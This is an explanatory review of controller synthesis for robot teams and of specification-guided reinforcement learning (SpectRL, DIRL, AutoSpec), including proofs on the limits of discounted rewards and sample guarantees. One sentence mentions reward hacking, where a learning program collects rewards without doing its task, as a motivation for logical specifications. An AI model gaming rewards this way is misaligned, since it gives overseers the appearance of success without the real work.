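A limited view makes the problem harder because the controlled robots must track every place an uncontrolled robot might be. The algorithm builds a new game whose states are sets of possible positions, and in the worst case this game is exponentially larger. The compositional method builds these sets separately for each small game. The 2018 article explains how to construct only the part of the new game reachable from the start. Alur and colleagues report that the exponential growth did not occur in their tests, because the robots could see only nearby cells.

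### What the method requires of the robots

The possible moves of each robot must depend only on its own state. This suits robots driving around a floor, but not two robots carrying the same table. The controlled robots must also cooperate fully, while the uncontrolled ones may be hostile. The 2018 article suggests that a future version could let the user specify which robots cooperate on which objective.

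The controlled robots also have to share everything they observe, instantly and without errors. Alur and colleagues assume this because the general problem of several players with different partial information is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Each controller chooses its robot's action based on the team's shared information, so the robots need constant communication when they run, even though the method computes their controllers in parts.

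The uncontrolled robots in the tests were simple opponents. Each stayed in its starting row and moved only left or right, so it could never follow a controlled robot into another row. The method can also be applied to opponents that move freely, but these timings do not measure how well it performs against them.

### Building from reusable controllers

A problem can also contain the same small task many times. For such problems, Alur and colleagues, in their other 2016 paper, synthesize controllers with parameters, such as the vehicle's starting cell. In one example, a car is on a two-lane road eight cells long, with another vehicle approaching. The designer asks for a controller that moves the car forward one cell from any starting cell without a collision. The algorithm constructs the controller and finds the starting cells for which it is correct: all except those at the far end. Using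 this controller seven times takes the car along the whole road.

Each controller has an interface that lists where it may start, which states it may pass through and where it may finish. A second algorithm uses only these interfaces to choose which controller to run next and with which parameter values. In the paper's case study, a vehicle crosses a network of one-way streets by running a "three cells east" controller six times and then a "one cell north" controller four times. Both controllers avoid another vehicle. The paper reports no running times for this example.

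The interfaces keep the second algorithm simple, but they leave out the order of events. Suppose a controller moves a robot from cell 1 to cell 4, one cell at a time. The robot always passes through cell 3, but the controller's interface lists cell 3 only as a place the robot may visit. If the objective is to visit cell 3, the algorithm cannot verify that this controller achieves it. The method is therefore incomplete, though it is sound. More detailed interfaces would fix this but make the game larger.

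### Splitting a specification only where it comes apart

Later work has looked for parts that need no coordination. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, divide an LTL specification into parts that share inputs but no outputs. Their faster algorithm rewrites the formula as a list of requirements joined by "and", links any two outputs that appear in the same requirement, and makes each connected group a separate synthesis problem. Each part has its own controller, and the controllers cannot conflict because no two set the same output. The whole specification is realizable exactly when every part is.

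This avoids the 2015 paper's search for assumptions and the 2016 method's repeated solving, but it applies to fewer problems. In the example with four robots, R1 and R2 share a requirement, as do R2 and R3, so all three controlled robots belong to one group and the algorithm would not split the problem. It could do so only if the controlled robots did not have to avoid one another.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the algorithm on 346 specifications from an annual synthesis competition, 207 of which have more than one output. It split 39 of them and never took more than 26 milliseconds. With this step added, the synthesis tool BoSy solved nine more of the 39 within an hour, and another tool, Strix, solved five more. BoSy took under 28 seconds to solve one specification that no tool in the 2020 competition had solved within an hour.

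Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that negotiation between components, as in assume-guarantee methods, adds enormous overhead and is often unnecessary for common benchmarks. Their results support this for specifications that split into independent parts. But a slower, exact version of their algorithm proved that 90 of the 207 specifications cannot be split into parts with separate outputs. For these problems, as for robots that must keep out of each other's way, the parts still have to constrain one another.

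## How does this work relate to Alur's reinforcement learning research?

Alur, Moarref and Topcu could construct correct controllers because they had a model listing every move the environment might make. From 2019, Alur worked with Osbert Bastani, Suguman Bansal and the doctoral student Kishor Jothimurugan at the University of Pennsylvania on tasks for which nobody has such a model. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns which actions to take by trying them out.

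Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) explain the motivation for the reinforcement learning (RL) research in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Synthesis algorithms accept a logical specification but need a model of the environment. RL algorithms don't need a model, but the user has to describe the task through rewards, which are numbers attached to individual steps. Poorly chosen rewards can cause reward hacking, where the program collects rewards without doing the task. The group wanted to use logical specifications without needing a model.

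### From an adversary to unknown probabilities

RL models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. The learner is not given these probabilities and can only observe the results of its actions, usually in a simulator. RL researchers call a strategy a policy.

| | Synthesis, 2013–2018 | Learning, from 2019 |
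|---|---|---|
| Environment | An opponent that may make any permitted move | An MDP with unknown probabilities |
| Designer supplies | The task and the environment's rules | The task and a simulator |
| Aim | Win every permitted play | Maximize the probability of success |
| States | Finitely many | Often continuous, such as positions and speeds |
| Result | A finite-state controller with a proof | Neural networks with a measured success rate |

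The 2021 paper also uses "reactive synthesis" for problems in which the probabilities are known. The changes from the earlier work are therefore that the environment acts at random instead of as an opponent, and that the probabilities are unknown.

An unrealizable specification can become easy to satisfy if the opponent moves at random. In Moarref's two-by-two grid, R2 can keep R1 out of cell 3 forever by moving back and forth between cells 4 and 3. Suppose instead that R2 tosses a coin to choose between its two neighbouring cells, and that R1 still moves after seeing R2's move. If R1 always takes the cell that R2 left free, the robots never collide, and R1 gets cell 3 at about half of the odd-numbered steps. R1 therefore visits cell 3 infinitely often with probability 1. R2 could still move between cells 4 and 3 forever, but the probability of this is 0. The missing assumption, that R2 is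 in cell 2 infinitely often, now holds with probability 1, so nobody has to add it. R1 still has no guarantee of reaching cell 3 if R2 is hostile.

### A language for tasks that end

The group's specification language is SpectRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) describe in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* and first presented in 2019. It has four constructs:

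- "Achieve *b*" means reaching a state in which condition *b* is true.
- "*Task* ensuring *b*" means doing the task while *b* stays true at every step.
- "*Task 1*; *task 2*" means doing the first task and then the second.
- "*Task 1* or *task 2*" means doing either.

SpectRL's "achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic, but a SpectRL task is complete after finitely many steps. It has no way to require that something happen infinitely often, as GR(1) goals do, and no way to express assumptions about the environment.

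In one example, a drone must fly to a point *q*, then return to a point *p*, while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel. If the reward were 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, a learner would have to complete the whole task by luck before getting any feedback. The SpectRL compiler instead generates rewards that measure progress. It scores "reach *q*" by the distance to *q* and "avoid the building" by the distance to the building. It takes the lower score when two conditions are joined by "and", and the higher when they are joined by "or". It also adds a memory of which subtasks are complete, because the drone should head for *q* before visiting it and for *p* afterwards. The learned policies succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on every task in the paper's benchmark.

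Jothimurugan and colleagues say that synthesis algorithms typically search exhaustively and so cannot handle continuous states and actions. This is only a partial reason to abandon synthesis, since Kress-Gazit and colleagues handled continuous workspaces in 2009 by dividing them into cells. The lack of a model of the system's dynamics is a stronger reason, because Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which Alur supervised, lists methods that synthesize controllers for physical systems when such a model is available.

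### Learning one leg at a time

A single neural network needs many more samples (individual steps of experience) to learn a longer task. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) address this in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* with an algorithm called DIRL, which trains a separate network for each subtask.

A later tutorial, also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), uses a warehouse robot to explain DIRL. The robot starts in region A and must visit one of two corners, C1 or C2, and then region B, while avoiding obstacles. No direct path leads from C2 to B, but the algorithm is not given this information.

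DIRL first turns the specification into an abstract graph. Its four vertices are the regions A, C1, C2 and B, and its four edges are the subtasks A to C1, A to C2, C1 to B, and C2 to B, each with the condition of avoiding obstacles. A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path through this graph from A to B. The algorithm then works as follows, with success rates invented for illustration:

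1. It trains a network for each edge out of A and estimates how often each one succeeds. Suppose the robot reaches C1 in 90 percent of runs and C2 in 95 percent.
2. It continues from C2, the region it can reach most reliably. It records where in C2 the robot arrives and trains a network to get from those positions to B. Suppose this succeeds only 2 percent of the time, so the whole route through C2 also succeeds about 2 percent of the time.
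3. C1 is now the most reliable region left. The algorithm trains a network from C1 to B, which succeeds, say, 90 percent of the time. The route through C1 then succeeds 81 percent of the time.
4. B is now the most reliable region left, so the algorithm stops and returns the two networks on the route through C1.

This is Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, which always continues from the nearest unexplored point. The algorithm adds distances, but the probabilities along a route multiply, so DIRL gives an edge with success probability *P* the length −log *P*. The shortest route is then the one most likely to succeed. A learner that just picked the easier first leg would go to C2 and get stuck.

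Training the previous leg first also lets DIRL train each network from the positions where the robot will arrive. A network trained from other positions may fail. However, DIRL must restart the simulator from states it has already visited, which is easy in software but harder with a physical robot.

In 2021, DIRL outperformed existing methods, including SpectRL's original one, at navigating through rooms and controlling a simulated robot arm. The number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the specification. According to the tutorial, it learned pick-and-place tasks with fewer than 400,000 samples.

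Later methods built on the same graph. Shukla, Burman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aim to use as few interactions with the environment as possible. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) makes each subtask's policy depend on the subtasks still to come. DIRL's networks don't account for later subtasks, so one may bring the robot to a part of C1 from which B is hard to reach.

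### Splitting at "then" instead of "and"

DIRL and the 2016 method for robot teams both break up a specification. The 2016 method splits it at "and", so all its small games run at the same time, while DIRL splits it at "then" and "or", so only one subtask is active at a time. DIRL copies the condition that applies throughout, avoiding obstacles, to every edge. Its subtasks affect each other only through the positions where one ends and the next begins.

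DIRL also commits to one policy per edge, whereas the 2016 method leaves such choices until the end. Alur, Moarref and Topcu's other 2016 method, which chains reusable controllers, is more similar to DIRL.

DIRL gives up several guarantees. It provides only a success rate estimated from trial runs, not a proof. It doesn't always find the best policy, because it maximizes a lower bound on the probability of success. If DIRL fails, there is no counter-strategy to show whether the task is impossible or the training went badly.

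In one chapter of the dissertation, Jothimurugan recovers a worst-case guarantee for a small race car with a neural network controller. An adversary chooses the sequence of track segments. For each type of segment, the method finds a set of entry conditions and a set of exit conditions, and verifies that a car entering within the first set leaves safely within the second. Each exit set fits within the entry set of the next segment, so the car is safe on any track made of these segments. For a version of the controller that observes the car's state directly, verifying a 90-degree turn took 24 checks averaging about four minutes each. The proof requires a model of the car, which ordinary RL does not need.

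Another chapter considers robots with different aims, a case the team method did not address. Each agent gets its own SpectRL task, and the algorithm looks for joint behaviour that serves the group well and where no agent can gain much by changing only its own behaviour.

### A reward that prefers the worse policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is worth 10 percent less for each step of delay. Discounting makes learning easier, but it can conflict with a specification such as "eventually reach the goal", which sets no deadline.

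Jothimurugan and colleagues show the conflict with a small MDP in which a robot starts with two options. The risky option takes it to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability one half. The safe option takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with a small probability at each step. Once at the goal, the robot stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step. The safe option is the better policy under the specification because it reaches the goal with probability 1.

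Suppose the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 percent per step and the discount factor is 0.9. If the gamble succeeds, the robot arrives after one step and earns 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, which adds up to 9. It succeeds half the time, so the gamble is worth 4.5. The safe option is worth

0.01 × 0.9² / (0.1 × 0.109) ≈ 0.74,

because the robot waits 100 steps on average and the discount has usually wiped out most of the reward by then. An algorithm that maximizes this reward therefore learns the policy that fails half the time.

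A discount factor closer to 1 would help. With a 1 percent chance of leaving, the safe option looks better once the factor exceeds 1/1.01, or about 0.9901. But with a 0.1 percent chance, the factor has to exceed about 0.9990. Whatever factor the user picks, a small enough chance of leaving makes the gamble look better, and the user doesn't know that chance in advance.

Alur and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that, for some specifications, every discounted reward makes a wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Averaging rewards over an infinite run instead of discounting them works for "eventually" and "always", but they prove that no finite-state reward scheme of this kind works for "infinitely often" in every environment. Such goals are central to GR(1), where synthesis handles them efficiently.

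### When no number of samples is enough

Ideally, an algorithm would learn directly from the specification, without rewards. The usual standard for a learning algorithm is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, after a bounded number of samples, the policy is near-optimal with high probability. The bound may depend on the number of states and actions and on the required precision, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

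The 2021 paper proves that no algorithm has this guarantee for "always stay safe" or "eventually reach the goal" over unlimited time. The tutorial's argument for "eventually" amounts to this example. A robot starts in one room and can move to a second, but cannot come back. Each room has a door to the goal, but only the first door ever opens in one version of the environment, and only the second in the other. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1 if it waits in the room whose door opens, and never reaches it if it waits in the other room.

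If the door that works opens once in a billion steps on average, a learner that takes a million samples will almost certainly see both doors shut. It cannot tell the two versions apart, so it must choose the same room in both, which is wrong in one of them. Taking more samples does not solve the problem, because the door may open even more rarely.

PAC algorithms exist if the learner knows a lower bound on all the non-zero transition probabilities, because it then knows how long to wait before concluding that a transition is impossible. Fu and Topcu showed in 2014 that knowing which transitions are possible is also enough. A deadline also helps. If the first *H* steps determine whether a run succeeds, the user can give a reward of 1 after step *H* for success and 0 for failure, and the best policy for this reward is also best for the specification. This approach covers SpectRL tasks with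 a time limit, but the sample bounds apply only to MDPs with finitely many states, so they do not cover DIRL's neural networks in continuous spaces.

The order of difficulty therefore differs between synthesis and reinforcement learning. Safety games are among the easiest to solve when the rules are known, but when the probabilities are unknown, no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee even for staying safe forever.

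### Repairing a task that is too hard to learn

The closest counterpart in RL to the 2013 repair algorithm comes from another group. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which modifies a SpectRL specification when an algorithm such as DIRL fails to learn it. AutoSpec finds an edge of the abstract graph with a low success rate, examines runs of the learned policy, and tries a series of changes. The table shows results from tests in a nine-room building, with each test designed around one kind of fault.

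| Fault | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the goal to the part that runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting positions are hopeless | Keep only the promising ones | 40% | 80% |

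If these changes fail, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region in the graph. On randomly generated maps of 100 rooms, it raised DIRL's success rate from about 20 percent to about 60 percent, though the appendix gives the final figure as about 50 percent. The average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. The paper's pseudocode keeps a change only if the success rate exceeds a threshold, which the experiments set at 99 percent. No result in the table exceeds that threshold, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule.

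Both methods try to solve the problem, diagnose the failure, change the specification and try again, but "refinement" means nearly opposite things in the two. The 2013 algorithm adds assumptions, which makes the system's task easier. AutoSpec makes the task stricter, so that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. The stricter task can still be easier to learn because it gives more guidance, as a waypoint does.

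The change to starting positions is a partial exception. If the region is a stop along the way, the previous policy can learn to arrive in a good position. But if the task begins there, the robot does not choose its position, and leaving out the bad ones amounts to assuming that the environment will not start it in one.

AutoSpec's diagnosis also rests on weaker evidence than a counter-strategy, which proves that no controller can succeed. Failed runs show only that one policy did badly. Most of AutoSpec's changes require some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined AutoSpec with the method of Shukla and colleagues on a 100-room task, some edges had no successful runs, and AutoSpec could not repair the specification. Learning and proof can be combined in some settings. For example, CLAPS (2023), an earlier method that Žikelić co-developed, learns neural network policies for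 SpectRL tasks with formal guarantees.

The AutoSpec paper cites neither the 2013 nor the 2015 paper by Alur, Moarref and Topcu. It describes AutoSpec as the first systematic approach to refining logical specifications based on learning failures.

### Did the synthesis work lead to the learning work?

Alur's RL research may have grown out of the synthesis project. The 2021 framework paper begins with reactive synthesis and presents RL as a way around one of its limits. Both projects use temporal logic and break large problems into parts.

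But there is little direct evidence that Alur's reinforcement learning research grew out of this work. The 2021 paper, Jothimurugan's dissertation and the 2025 tutorial cite none of the joint papers by Alur, Moarref and Topcu. The dissertation does cite a 2020 paper by Moarref and Kress-Gazit on robot swarms, as an example of synthesis that requires a model. Alur's list of online talks includes a 2023 tutorial on specification-guided RL and a 2004 talk on games for designing reactive systems, but no title mentions the repair of GR(1) specifications. None of these sources states that one project led to the other.

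Topcu is the clearest documented link. Both the 2021 paper and the tutorial cite Fu and Topcu's 2014 work on learning under temporal logic constraints, which appeared a year after the first counter-strategy paper. They also draw on a 2017 paper that Topcu wrote with Michael Littman and others, which showed that a tiny change in the transition probabilities can completely change which policy is best for a logical specification. The proof that PAC guarantees are impossible relies on the same fact. The 2021 paper thanks Topcu for comments on an early version. Topcu was already working on learning from temporal logic during the synthesis project, five years before Alur's group presented SpectRL.
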